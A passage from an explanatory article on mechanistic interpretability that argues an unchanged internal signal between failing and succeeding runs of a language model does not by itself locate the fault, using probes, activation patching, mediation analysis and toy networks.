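# Locating a model failure by finding which internal signals stay unchanged

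## The argument and the tools for testing it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers record the numbers that a network computes between input and output, look for structure in them, and change some of them to see what happens. Much of this work is diagnostic. When a language model gets a question wrong, researchers may compare that run (one pass through the network) with similar runs that produced right answers. If an internal signal looks the same in the failed and successful runs, they usually conclude that the fault lies elsewhere, most often at a later stage. This is an argument by elimination, like that of a mechanic who finds fuel reaching the engine and moves on to the spark plugs.

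In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven chat models bracketed lists of 3 to 15 common words and asked how many items each list held. One model, R1-Distill Qwen 32B, answered correctly for 40% of 520 lists. The researchers then trained a probe, a small predictor fitted to the network's internal values, to read the true length just before the answer appears. The probe gave the right length 93.8% of the time when the model had answered correctly and 93.3% of the time when it had answered wrongly. The count seems to survive in the failing runs, so Ait Hou and colleagues place the failure in the late steps that should turn the count into an answer.

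Other papers make similar arguments. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that recovered the right answer on 74% of the trials where the model chose a wrong one, and takes this as support for a "present but not used" hypothesis. *Legible Failures* (2026) makes probe accuracy on wrong trials a standard measure of what a model "held but did not use".

Written out, the argument has four premises:

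1. The signal is the same in failing and succeeding runs.
2. The model uses the signal to produce its answer.
3. The measurement would have shown a difference large enough to matter.
4. Nothing that bypasses the signal carries the fault.

If all four conditions hold, the fault arises somewhere after the signal. The two probe accuracies in the counting study are evidence about only the first condition. There, "the same" means that the probe reads the correct value equally often, since the internal state itself differs between a list of nine and a list of twelve.

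The argument's weakest premise is that the model uses the signal. If no later step used the count, a probe would still read it as accurately in wrong runs as in right ones. Equal probe accuracy is therefore consistent with a correct count followed by a later failure, but also with a count that is only a by-product and an answer that comes from somewhere else. Ait Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a high probe score does not show that the model's output stage uses the direction the probe found.

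The third premise can fail because the probe is too coarse. The probe predicts a number and rounds it, so internal states that it decodes as 10.6 and 11.4 both count as a correct 11. Later layers may still treat those two states differently.

### What is inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and its position, and then passes through a stack of layers (60 of them in DeepSeek V3, a large open model). Every layer contains attention heads and an MLP, short for multilayer perceptron. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, while the MLP works on one position at a time. Both add their results to the residual stream. Sun, Zhang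 and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the two steps of layer *l* as

Z′ₗ = Zₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(Norm(Zₗ₋₁))

Zₗ = Z′ₗ + MLPₗ(Norm(Z′ₗ))

where Z holds the residual stream at all positions and Norm rescales it. After the last layer a fixed output map, the unembedding, converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Under greedy decoding the highest score wins.

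The plus signs matter for the elimination argument because a late component can override an earlier one without cancelling what it wrote. It can add a bigger push toward another answer and leave the earlier signal readable. Something like this seems to happen when Qwen 2.5 32B, another of the seven counting models, is given a list of eleven items. After the leading "1", the model gives probability 0.885 to "2" as the next digit and 0.111 to the correct "1". The correct digit shows up clearly in the middle layers, but late layers override it.

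### Reading and changing internal values

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a model's internal values. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models questions such as whether an image contained a blue sphere, and their probes could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the questions didn't mention. Information is decodable if a probe can extract it in this way. The model uses that information only if changing it changes the model's output, and a probe cannot establish that, however accurate it is.

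The logit lens needs no training because it applies the model's own output map to an intermediate state, as if the remaining layers would add nothing. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3 on sums like the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. Both atomic numbers could be read with the lens before the model answered.

Their experiment contains a second, better supported elimination argument. They put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between question and answer, and found that the model does part of the calculation at those positions. In failing runs, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing. The sum appeared among the top two numeric tokens in 21.7% of succeeding runs and 2.0% of failing ones. For Kimi K2, a second large open model, the figures were 11.2% and 0.7%. Brauer and colleagues conclude that retrieval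 works and addition fails. This argument relies on both a signal that stays and a later one that goes missing, which narrows the search to the steps between them.

The same data show that a measuring tool can itself create a difference between succeeding and failing runs. On DeepSeek V3, both numbers ranked in the top two in 34% of succeeding runs and 55% of failing runs. Brauer and colleagues are surely right that this is because no sum competes with the two numbers for those places in failing runs, so the gap is not evidence that the model retrieves facts better when it is about to fail. The lens is also unreliable in early layers, and it misses anything that does not point toward a word in the vocabulary.

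Testing whether a model uses a signal requires intervening on it. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average or an unrelated value. If the model stops completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" when an attention head's output is set to its average over many prompts, that head mattered for the completion. Ablation is imprecise because it removes everything the head was doing, including anything unrelated to landmarks.

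Activation patching is more selective. It copies an internal value from one run, the donor run, into another and observes the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs: a clean one ("The Eiffel Tower is in", answer "Paris"), a corrupted one ("The Colosseum is in"), and a patched one, which repeats the corrupted run with one component's value taken from the clean run. They score the result by how much of the gap it closes:

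restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

Patching can go in either direction. Copying a value from a succeeding run into a failing one tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the right answer, such as whether the Eiffel Tower value changes "Rome" to "Paris". Copying a value from a failing run into a succeeding one tests whether the original value was necessary to maintain the right answer, such as whether the Colosseum value stops the model from answering "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither result implies the other. The results can differ when components interact, meaning that one component's effect depends on the values of others.

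They also point out that patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. With the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it will find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not the ones that determine that the answer should be a country, since those do the same thing in both runs. If a signal is exactly equal in a failing and a succeeding run, copying it from one to the other changes nothing, however much the model depends on it. Testing whether the model uses a signal therefore requires a donor run in which the signal has a different value.

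Brauer and colleagues ran a test of this sort. They paired sums that shared one number and differed in the other, and copied the model's stored state at the filler positions from one sum (the donor) into the other. Copying all the filler positions moved the donor's answer up by 70 places in the model's ranking of possible answers. Copying only the 12 positions where the lens could read the differing number moved it up by 65, and copying the other 41 moved it up by 12. This is decent evidence that the model uses the number the lens can read. Complete swaps of the answer are much rarer, though. They happened 13% of the time in a related experiment with a single retrieved fact, so the output evidently doesn't depend on the filler alone.

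### Why the unchanged signal is always partial

Suppose that a set of internal values forms a complete cut: everything that passes from earlier to later stages has to go through it. Call its contents *c* and the weights of the later stages *w*. In a deterministic network the output is then some fixed function,

output = G(*c*, *w*)

and two runs with the same *c* and the same *w* must give the same output. Turn that around. If the outputs differ, then something at the cut differed, or the later weights differed, or chance came in somewhere.

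The weights may differ when the comparison is between two versions of a model, such as before and after fine-tuning. Chance usually comes from sampling, in which the model draws its next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Outputs can still vary with sampling off. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports variation between repeated runs at temperature 0, the setting that should always select the top token, and attributes it to the servers and graphics processors. But for one model under greedy decoding on stable hardware, the only explanation left is the first, that the internal state at the cut was different.

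So in any case worth investigating, the later stages must receive more than the unchanged signal. That signal is the part of the state in which a particular measurement detected no difference.

The residual stream at *all* positions after a given layer is a complete cut, but the stream at the final position alone is one only at the very end. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls the last token's stream "a full bottleneck" for the computation at that position. The qualification matters because later attention heads can still bring in information from other positions, bypassing that bottleneck.

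After the last layer there are no attention heads left, so the final position's vector is a complete cut, meaning that it alone determines the prediction for the next token. Ait Hou and colleagues took their reported probe accuracies at this layer. Suppose the model answers "9" for one list of nine and "8" for another. The two vectors must differ in a way that affects the output map's result, even if the probe reads nine from both. Taken literally, the elimination argument would then rule out every layer and place the fault in the output map. Ait Hou and colleagues don't conclude that. For the Qwen models they suspect a late MLP, whose contribution the last-layer vector already contains. The count is therefore still readable after the suspected fault, so finding it there doesn't rule out the earlier layers.

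### Three things "where the fault is" can mean

Locating a failure can mean finding where two runs first differ. If the prompts are different, that place is the input, which is uninformative, so in practice people look for the first place where some chosen signal differs. The answer then depends on which signals they chose.

A second meaning is the component that departs from what it ought to do. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* distinguishes a defect, which is a flaw in the code, from an infection, which is the bad program state that the defect creates when it executes, and from a failure, which is what the user sees. A defect may cause no infection, and an infection may cause no failure. A network's weights correspond to the code. They are identical in failing and succeeding runs of the same model, so a defect in them can be present in both.

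Suppose a late MLP adds the same push toward even numbers on every list. This does no harm on a list of eight, but on a list of nine it makes the model answer "8". The MLP's output is the same in both runs and the model uses it, yet the MLP is the faulty component. Anyone who rules out components because their output is unchanged will miss it. The counting probe avoids this mistake because it checks the signal against the list's true length as well as against the other run. Many comparisons have no such outside standard. Calling a component faulty also requires an account of what it should do, which is often the hard part for a trained network.

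The third meaning is a place where a repair works, and there are usually many such places. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) copied residual-stream states from runs with an original name into runs with a swapped name, one layer at a time. Copying the states at certain marker tokens restored almost nothing before layer 13 and more than half of the original behaviour at layer 16. The same copy completed the repair at any layer after the information from the name had reached the markers. The repair therefore works at many layers later than the one where the name first made a difference. Sun and colleagues caution more generally that a module can look critical under patching because it gathers or amplifies upstream signals, even though the ability being studied is stored in other weights.

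Program repair shows the same loose link between locating a fault and fixing it. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) studied AI agents that fix bugs and found that successful fixes often went outside the locations in the reference patch. Giving the agents the output of fault-finding tools lowered the success rate in 17 of 18 settings, by up to 4.45 percentage points, and barely raised it in the other.

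A repair can also do damage elsewhere. Reversing and halving the output of the suspected late MLP fixed about 20% of held-out odd-length failures in Qwen 32B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes much the same odd-to-even mistake. In Qwen, the change repaired 84 cases and broke 182. Such an intervention gives some evidence of where the output is sensitive, but it would be a stretch to say it locates a fault.

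### "No difference found" and "shown to be equal"

The first premise of the elimination argument is that a signal stayed the same, and researchers often support it with a comparison that found no difference. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a small or noisy comparison will miss nearly any difference. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe a case where two training methods scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. With two training runs per method, a test had about a 3% chance of certifying that the methods were equal to within 0.01. Even if the methods had been identical, an 80% chance would have required about twelve runs each.

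An ordinary significance test starts by assuming there is no difference, whereas an equivalence test assumes that the true difference is at least as large as a margin. The researcher fixes this margin before the experiment, and any smaller difference counts as unimportant. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one against the upper edge of the margin and one against the lower. At the usual 5% level, both tests reject the starting assumption exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) adds two other verdicts, "different" when the interval lies entirely outside the margin and "inconclusive" when it crosses an edge.

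The counts that Ait Hou and colleagues publish are enough to try this on three of their models. The calculation uses an illustrative margin of five percentage points and the standard normal approximation for the difference between two proportions.

| Model | Wrong answers (of 520) | Probe correct, failing runs | Probe correct, succeeding runs | Difference, with 90% interval (points) | Verdict at ±5 points |
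|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 311 | 93.3% | 93.8% | 0.5 (−3.1 to 4.1) | equivalent |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 154 | 85.1% | 95.4% | 10.3 (5.2 to 15.4) | different |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 59 | 86.4% | 97.0% | 10.6 (3.1 to 18.0) | inconclusive |

The two ordinary Qwen models have nearly the same gap but get different verdicts, because the larger one made only 59 mistakes to analyze. Models that make few mistakes are hard to diagnose this way. *Legible Failures* does not report the figure for any model with fewer than 30 failures, which excluded two of its sixteen models.

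The verdict also depends on the margin. With a margin of three points instead of five, the result for R1-Distill would be inconclusive too. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compared variants of a language model by their prediction loss, found 5 of 10 pairs equivalent at a margin of 0.02 and all 10 at 0.03. It also reports a control comparison in which the same procedure did detect a difference, which is evidence that the measurement was sensitive enough to find one. For an elimination argument, the natural margin is the smallest change in the signal that would alter the answer. Researchers can find it by intervening on the signal, shifting it by increasing amounts until the output changes. The margin of five points of probe accuracy has no such justification, which weakens any equivalence verdict based on it.

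An average can also hide large differences that cancel out, and larger samples do not fix this. Suppose there are 100 matched pairs of runs, and a shift of one unit in some signal is enough to change the answer. In 50 pairs the signal is two units lower in the failing run, and in the other 50 it is two units higher. The average difference is zero, with a 90% interval of about ±0.33, so the signal passes an equivalence test with a margin of half a unit. But it differs in every pair, and in half of them the drop could account for the whole failure. The remedy is to examine the difference within each pair and report how many differences exceed the margin, as well as their mean.

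Real pairs do cancel this way. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the two-number sums by only about three percentage points, from 21.1% to 24.1% with dots. With counting numbers as the filler, 135 of 1,500 questions went from wrong to right, so some eighty or ninety others must have gone from right to wrong to keep the net gain that small.

The counting lists are not matched pairs, which is a problem for the table above. Lists of length 11, 13 and 15 make up 23% of the total, but 69% of the cases where Qwen 32B was wrong and the probe was right. Comparing the model's failed runs with its successful ones therefore largely compares long, odd-length lists with all the others, and some of the ten-point gap may reflect how hard those lengths are for the probe.

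## Small networks in which the fault is known

Nobody knows for certain where a fault lies in a trained language model, so an elimination argument can't be checked against a known answer. The networks below have only a few numbers each, and their faults are built in. In each network, some signal is exactly equal in a successful run and a failing run. The elimination argument locates the fault correctly in only one of them.

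### Two models that share a complete cut

Take a network that should double the first of two numbers. From the inputs x₁ and x₂ it computes a sum and a difference,

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ − x₂

and then adds them, which gives 2x₁. Call this model A. Model B has the same first layer but a bad output weight, so it adds only half of h₂. For the inputs 3 and 2, both models have h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 1. Model A outputs 5 + 1 = 6, which is right, and model B outputs 5 + 0.5 = 5.5.

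The two hidden values form a complete cut because everything that reaches the output passes through them. They are equal in both models, and A computes the right answer from them, so the elimination argument works here and B must go wrong after the cut. The argument needs two models because a single deterministic model always produces the same output from the same values at a complete cut.

Locating the fault also requires both hidden values. Model C has A's output weights but a faulty first layer that halves h₂. For inputs 3 and 2, C has h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0.5, and it outputs 5.5. B and C give the same output for every input, and h₁ is always the same in both as in A. A researcher who recorded only h₁ would therefore draw the same conclusion about both models and be wrong about C.

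Even for B, "after the cut" only describes where the two models differ. A repair could be made elsewhere, since doubling the first-layer weights that produce h₂ would make B right on every input. B is already right when the two inputs are equal, because h₂ is then 0 and the bad weight has no effect. A test set containing only such inputs would show no failures.

### A perfect copy with no effect

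Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a network that adds three digits, i, j and k. It has three hidden units:

u₁ = i + j

u₂ = i + j + k

u₃ = k

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is u₂. A probe can read i + j from u₁ and k from u₃ without error, but neither unit affects the output.

Their network always adds correctly. Halving the weight from j to u₂, from 1 to 0.5, gives it a fault. For the digits 3, 0 and 4 the output is still 7. For 1, 2 and 4 it should also be 7, but u₂ is now 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. In both runs u₁ and u₃ have their correct values, 3 and 4.

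The network has the right values for i + j and k, but it never adds u₁ to u₃. Instead, it computes i + j a second time inside u₂, gets 2 instead of 3, and then correctly adds k to that. Reasoning by elimination from the two right values would place the fault in the last step, the addition of k, even though that step works.

Geiger and colleagues test for this with an interchange intervention, their name for activation patching. For example, the network runs on 1, 2 and 3, but with u₁ replaced by its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the network used u₁ as its partial sum, the output would become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In their original network, where u₁ has an output weight of zero, the output stays at 6.

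Geiger and colleagues found the same thing in BERT, an early transformer, after training it to judge how one sentence relates logically to another. It was correct on 88.5% of a hard test set. They used probes to look for an intermediate result that a person might work out, the logical relation between the two sentences' object phrases, and found it at nearly every location they tried. Swapping values between runs showed that the model used it to produce the answer at only a few of those locations. Someone diagnosing a failure in this model could easily find an intact signal in a place that has no effect on the answer.

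### A signal that is always too weak

In the next network, an answer is right when the product of two internal values, m × b, is at least 1. The value of m is 1 in both runs, while b is 1.2 in the successful run and 0.6 in the failing one. The natural conclusion is that b is at fault and m is fine, and copying b from the successful run into the failing one repairs the answer.

But the designer meant m to be 2. With m = 2 and b unchanged, the failing run has a product of 1.2 and succeeds. If b varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across inputs, the network as designed never fails, while the network with m = 1 fails half the time. The variation in b explains why one run failed and another succeeded, but failures occur at all because m is too low. Comparing runs can reveal only the variation in b, because m is the same in every run.

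Real models contain nearly constant signals that they need in order to work. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few internal values are thousands of times larger than the rest and hardly change from one text to another. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median value was about 0.2. Replacing these large values with their averages left mean accuracy on five benchmarks at 68.9%. Replacing them with zero cut it to 36.8% and left the model unable to predict ordinary text. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did not lower performance.

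*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports similar stability across tasks and inputs in Qwen3-4B, a newer model. Neither study shows that any of these constants causes mistakes by being too weak. If one did, comparing failing and succeeding runs would be a poor way to detect it.

### A signal that never moves

The last of the four networks should copy its input x, which is either 0 or 1, to an internal value m, and then copy m to the output. Because of a fault, m stays at 0 whatever the input. The output is therefore always 0, which is correct only when x is 0.

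Here m is the same in both runs, the network uses it, the measurement is exact, and nothing bypasses m. All four premises of the elimination argument, taken literally, hold, but its conclusion is false. This is consistent with the rule that equal values at a complete cut give equal outputs. The two runs do give the same output, but their correct answers differ.

The signal therefore has to have the correct value for the failing run, not just the same value as in the succeeding run. A probe scored against x would reveal the stuck signal immediately, because m matches x in every succeeding run and in no failing one. The stricter premise also catches the weak signal, which is 1 where it should be 2. To apply it, the researcher has to know the right value, and sometimes the right strength as well. Something close to a stuck signal can occur in models that take images, when the image encoder gives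 nearly identical vectors to two visibly different pictures.

### What patching can measure

Mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics, splits the effect of a change in input according to the routes it takes. A mediator is an internal quantity through which the change can affect the output. Write *a* for the input of the succeeding run and *a*′ for the input of the failing run. M(*a*) is the value that the mediator takes on input *a*, and Y(*a*, M(*a*′)) is the output when the network runs on *a* but the mediator has its value from the other run. Y(*a*) is short for Y(*a*, M(*a*)), the ordinary output. Four quantities matter here:

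- Total effect: TE = Y(*a*) − Y(*a*′)
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(*a*, M(*a*)) − Y(*a*, M(*a*′))
- Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(*a*′, M(*a*)) − Y(*a*′, M(*a*′))
- Mediated interaction: INT = Y(*a*) − Y(*a*′, M(*a*)) − Y(*a*, M(*a*′)) + Y(*a*′)

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how causal mediation effects correspond to patching experiments. Copying the mediator from the failing run into the succeeding one measures the natural indirect effect (NIE). Copying it from the succeeding run into the failing one measures the pure indirect effect (PIE). The mediated interaction (INT) is the difference between the two, so NIE = PIE + INT.

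The names are not standard. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) uses "natural indirect effect" for what the list above calls the pure indirect effect. Checking which run supplies the input is safer than relying on the name.

Suppose the output is the product m × b. The succeeding run has m = 2 and b = 3, and the failing run has m = 1 and b = 1. The outputs are 6 and 1, so the total effect is 5. Putting the failing run's m into the succeeding run lowers the output from 6 to 3, a natural indirect effect of 3. Putting the succeeding run's m into the failing run raises the output from 1 to 2, a pure indirect effect of 1. The difference between these two effects, 2, is the interaction, which arises because changing m changes the output more when b is larger. The remaining 2 of the total is the pure direct effect, Y(*a*, M(*a*′)) − Y(*a*′), which is the effect of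 changing b while m keeps its value from the failing run.

Now suppose the mediator is unchanged, so that M(*a*) = M(*a*′). The natural indirect effect is then Y(*a*, M(*a*)) − Y(*a*, M(*a*)) = 0, and the pure indirect effect is zero for the same reason. In the interaction, the first term cancels the third and the second cancels the fourth. However the network uses the mediator, only the total effect can still be nonzero, and all of it is direct.

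Patching therefore cannot confirm an elimination argument. The table shows what happens in the four small networks when a researcher copies the unchanged signal between the two runs, and when the researcher gives the failing run a different value instead.

| Network | Unchanged signal | Copied between the runs | Different value in the failing run | Actual fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cut (models A and B) | h₁ = 5, h₂ = 1 | no change | h₂ = 2 repairs it | output weight |
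| Unused copy | u₁ = 3 | no change | u₁ = 9 does nothing | weight from j to u₂ |
| Weak signal | m = 1 | no change | m = 2 repairs it | m |
| Stuck signal | m = 0 | no change | m = 1 repairs it | m |

If a signal is equal in two runs, patching it from one run into the other changes nothing, so the lack of effect is not a second finding. Giving the signal a different value does test whether the network uses it, and this distinguishes the unused copy from the other three networks. But it doesn't distinguish the shared cut from the weak and stuck signals. Changing h₂ repairs model B even though h₂ was already correct. To tell that the fault is in m and not in h₂, one has to know what value each should have had.

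When two runs match only in what a probe reads, copying the whole state from one run to the other could change the output. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that the differences the probe missed are harmless in that run. If the researcher copies only the part of the state that the probe reads, and that part is equal in both runs, the output is guaranteed not to change.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction is at most the product of the size of the change in the mediator, the size of the change in whatever bypasses it, and the maximum curvature of the later computation. A nearly unchanged signal therefore interacts little with the rest of the network, provided the later computation is reasonably smooth. The bound does not cover a hard threshold. For example, in the weak-signal network with b = 1, lowering m from 1.01 to 0.99 makes the network fail.

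Toy networks can also give a misleading idea of how much interaction to expect in trained models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interaction in 129 small transformers from a public benchmark, all built with Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into network weights. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every mediator and every pair of inputs. Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so effects mostly add up. The researchers found substantial interactions in GPT-2, which is a trained model.

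### Choosing a different value

The replacement value usually comes from a donor run, which must differ from the original run in the signal being tested. Heimersheim and Nanda mention an Italian version of "The Colosseum is in" as a donor for finding where the model represents language. Using it to test the landmark signal would show no effect, however important that signal was, because both prompts name the same landmark.

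In their work on BERT, Geiger and colleagues counted a swap as successful when the model's new answer matched the one their hypothesis predicted. Some swaps replace a value with an equivalent one, so the hypothesis predicts no change, and a swap at a location that plays no role in the answer would also count as successful. They therefore focused on swaps that should change the answer.

Ablation does not solve the problem. In the stuck-signal network, m and its average are both 0, so replacing m with either zero or its average changes nothing. In the weak-signal network, replacing m with its average also changes nothing. Zeroing m there would break the succeeding run, which would prove that the network uses m but not that m is too small. Raising m step by step would be more informative, since the failing run recovers once m passes about 1.67.

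### The reference interaction

When the mediator is unchanged, the whole difference between two runs counts as a direct effect. For the weak-signal network that label is misleading, because whether b matters depends on how large m is. Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, proposed a four-way decomposition that makes this dependence visible. It compares the mediator's actual value with a fixed reference level, m\*, which the analyst chooses. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the two new parts as

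CDE(m\*) = Y(*a*, m\*) − Y(*a*′, m\*)

INTref(m\*) = [Y(*a*, M(*a*′)) − Y(*a*′)] − CDE(m\*)

The controlled direct effect, CDE, is the difference that would remain between the runs if the mediator were at m\* in both. The reference interaction, INTref, is the difference at the mediator's actual value minus the difference at m\*. Together with the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction, they add up to the total effect. For an unchanged mediator this reduces to

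TE = CDE(m\*) + INTref(m\*)

Pearl imagines a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on the drug. If aspirin does nothing by itself, his recovery is entirely mediated interaction, because being on the drug leads him to take the aspirin that makes it work. A different patient takes aspirin every day for a bad back. Her aspirin intake is the same with and without the drug, so both indirect effects and the mediated interaction are zero. With "no aspirin" as the reference level, the controlled direct effect is also zero, and her recovery is entirely reference interaction. Comparing her treated and untreated days would show no difference in aspirin, even though the drug would do nothing without aspirin.

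The weak-signal network behaves like the second patient. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the total effect is 1. When the reference level m\* is 2, the value in the design, both runs succeed at that level. The controlled direct effect is then 0 and the reference interaction is 1, so the entire difference between the runs depends on m being 1 instead of 2.

The result depends on the choice of reference. With m\* = 1.5, the failing run has a product of 0.9 and still fails, so the controlled direct effect is 1 and the reference interaction is 0. The decomposition gives the consequences of a weak m only after someone has specified what m should be, so it cannot be used to discover that m is too weak.

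These effects also depend on the scale of the output. If the output is the raw product m × b instead of the right-or-wrong score, the total effect is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. At m\* = 2 the products are 2.4 and 1.2, so the controlled direct effect is 1.2 and the reference interaction is −0.6. Restoring m widens the gap between the products even though it makes both answers right, so the right-or-wrong score seems better for judging a repair.

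A fixed reference level does not suit the stuck signal, because m should be 0 in one run and 1 in the other. Setting m\* = 1 repairs the failing run but breaks the succeeding one. On the right-or-wrong scale, this gives a controlled direct effect of −1 and a reference interaction of 2, which add up to 1 but are not much use for diagnosis. The repair has to set m to the right value for each input.

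### Influences that cancel

A signal can also stay the same because two changes upstream of it cancel out. Suppose m = u − v and the answer is right when the score 2m − u is positive. In the successful run, u = 3 and v = 1, so m is 2 and the score is 1. In the failing run, an early fault adds 2 to both u and v, making them 5 and 3, so m is still 2 but the score is −1.

The network uses m, and m has its proper value in the failing run. The fault is nevertheless upstream, and it reaches the output through the direct connection from u. What fails is the premise that nothing bypassing the signal carries the fault. Patching gives some odd results here:

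| Copied into the failing run | m | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 2 | −1 | wrong |
| u | 0 | −3 | wrong |
| v | 4 | 3 | right |
| u and v | 2 | 1 | right |
| u, along its direct connection only | 2 | 1 | right |

Restoring u makes the score worse because it upsets the balance that kept m at 2. Restoring v produces the right answer, but only by pushing m to 4, a value it has in neither run. The last row uses path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as letting a patch affect only one target component, not everything downstream. Only this experiment isolates the path through which the fault causes the error.

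Exact cancellation between unrelated influences would be a coincidence, but it is less surprising when a single cause produces both. Pearl cites a birth-control pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. If the two effects were equally strong, thrombosis would be as common among women who took the pill as among those who didn't.

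Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, retells a philosopher's example in which one influence is a response to the other. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder, so survival does not depend on the boulder. But the boulder may go on to flatten a hut further down, and checking whether the hiker survived would not explain that damage.

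Transformers compensate for changes in the scale of the residual stream, because each component receives a rescaled copy of it. Doubling the whole stream therefore leaves a component's input and output almost unchanged, while the stream carries the doubled values forward. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) in the succeeding run and (6, 8) in the failing run, and the model answers correctly if the first number ends up larger. The component adds (1.5, 0) in both runs, so the succeeding run ends with (4.5, 4) and the failing run with (7.5, 8). The component's input and output are the same in both runs, but in the failing run its output is too small relative to the stream to make the first number larger.

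Comparing the full residual stream would have revealed the difference. Mueller suggests that the entire residual vector at the end of a layer could be a bottleneck, but sees no reason to expect a single neuron or attention head to be one.

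## Forbidden words: runs that separate only in late layers

Chat models sometimes give an answer that the user has just forbidden. For example, a model asked to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris" may still answer "Paris". Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Until layer 22, the logit lens shows no difference between runs that break the rule and runs that keep it. The early layers could still contribute to the failure, because the logit lens reads them too poorly to rule them out.

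### The task and the pressure measure

Rana assembled 2,500 prompts with one expected answer each, such as "The capital of France is" (Paris) or "Spill the" (beans). Each prompt has a baseline version that asks for exactly one English word, and a second version that adds an instruction not to use the expected word anywhere in the answer.

Some words are harder to avoid than others. Rana's measure of this, semantic pressure, is the probability that the model begins its answer with the word when nothing forbids it:

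P₀ = Σ P(*v*) × P(the word ends after *v*)

The sum runs over the spellings *v* of the word, with and without capitals or a leading space. The second factor stops "Parisian" from counting as "Paris".

With the instruction in place, Rana drew 16 random answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers at pressures below 0.2 and in 44% at pressures of 0.8 or more. Pressure predicts these averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around them.

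The comparisons of internal signals use a different definition of failure, counting a prompt as a failure if the model's greedy answer contains the forbidden word. This gives 624 failures and 1,876 successes, and some of the successes are prompts where a few of the random answers contained the word. Failures have much higher pressure on average (0.80 against 0.39), so Rana compares the two groups within five pressure bins. This removes an obvious confounder, but the groups still contain different questions about different words.

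### Curves that coincide until layer 22

Rana applied the lens at every layer to the position where the answer begins and recorded the probability of the forbidden word's first token. The probability stays near zero in all groups through layer 21. In the highest pressure bin and without the instruction, it then climbs to 0.94 for failures and 0.93 for successes. With the instruction, it ends at 0.86 for failures and 0.22 for successes.

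Rana also calculated how much each component adds directly to the forbidden word's logit. In the same bin, the last layer's MLP adds 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while its attention heads subtract 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Rana describes most failures as suppression that never takes effect in the final layers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly reports that, on questions containing a negation, the model has working mechanisms for negation, but other mechanisms outweigh them in later layers.

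These figures show where the difference reaches the output vocabulary, but not where it began. The last layer has the same weights in every run, so its MLP can have a stronger effect in failures only because it receives a different input.

Attention to the forbidden word is a second signal that stays nearly the same in failures and successes. Rana found that the word got more attention than the "Do not" in front of it in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. In the highest pressure bin, average attention to the word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. This is good evidence against the explanation that the model fails when it attends to the word and neglects "Do not". Attention could still work less well in one group than in the other, because averages over heads can hide differences between individual heads, and an attention weight measures only how strongly a head reads from a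 position, not what it copies.

### Why readings near zero can hide a difference

Rana writes that there is "no meaningful difference between conditions or outcomes" in layers 0 to 21. This is a fair description of the lens readings, but the layers themselves may still differ, because real differences may not show up when every reading is at the bottom of the scale. Statisticians call this a floor effect.

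Part of the trouble is that the lens turns logits into probabilities. Suppose that the vocabulary contains 150,000 other tokens, each with a logit of 0 throughout. If the forbidden word has logit *x*, its probability is

e^*x* / (e^*x* + 150,000)

For example, the word's early logit might be 1 in a successful run and 4 in a failed one, and the late layers might add 10 to both.

| | Succeeding run | Failing run |
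|---|---|---|
| Early logit | 1 | 4 |
| Early lens probability | 0.00002 | 0.0004 |
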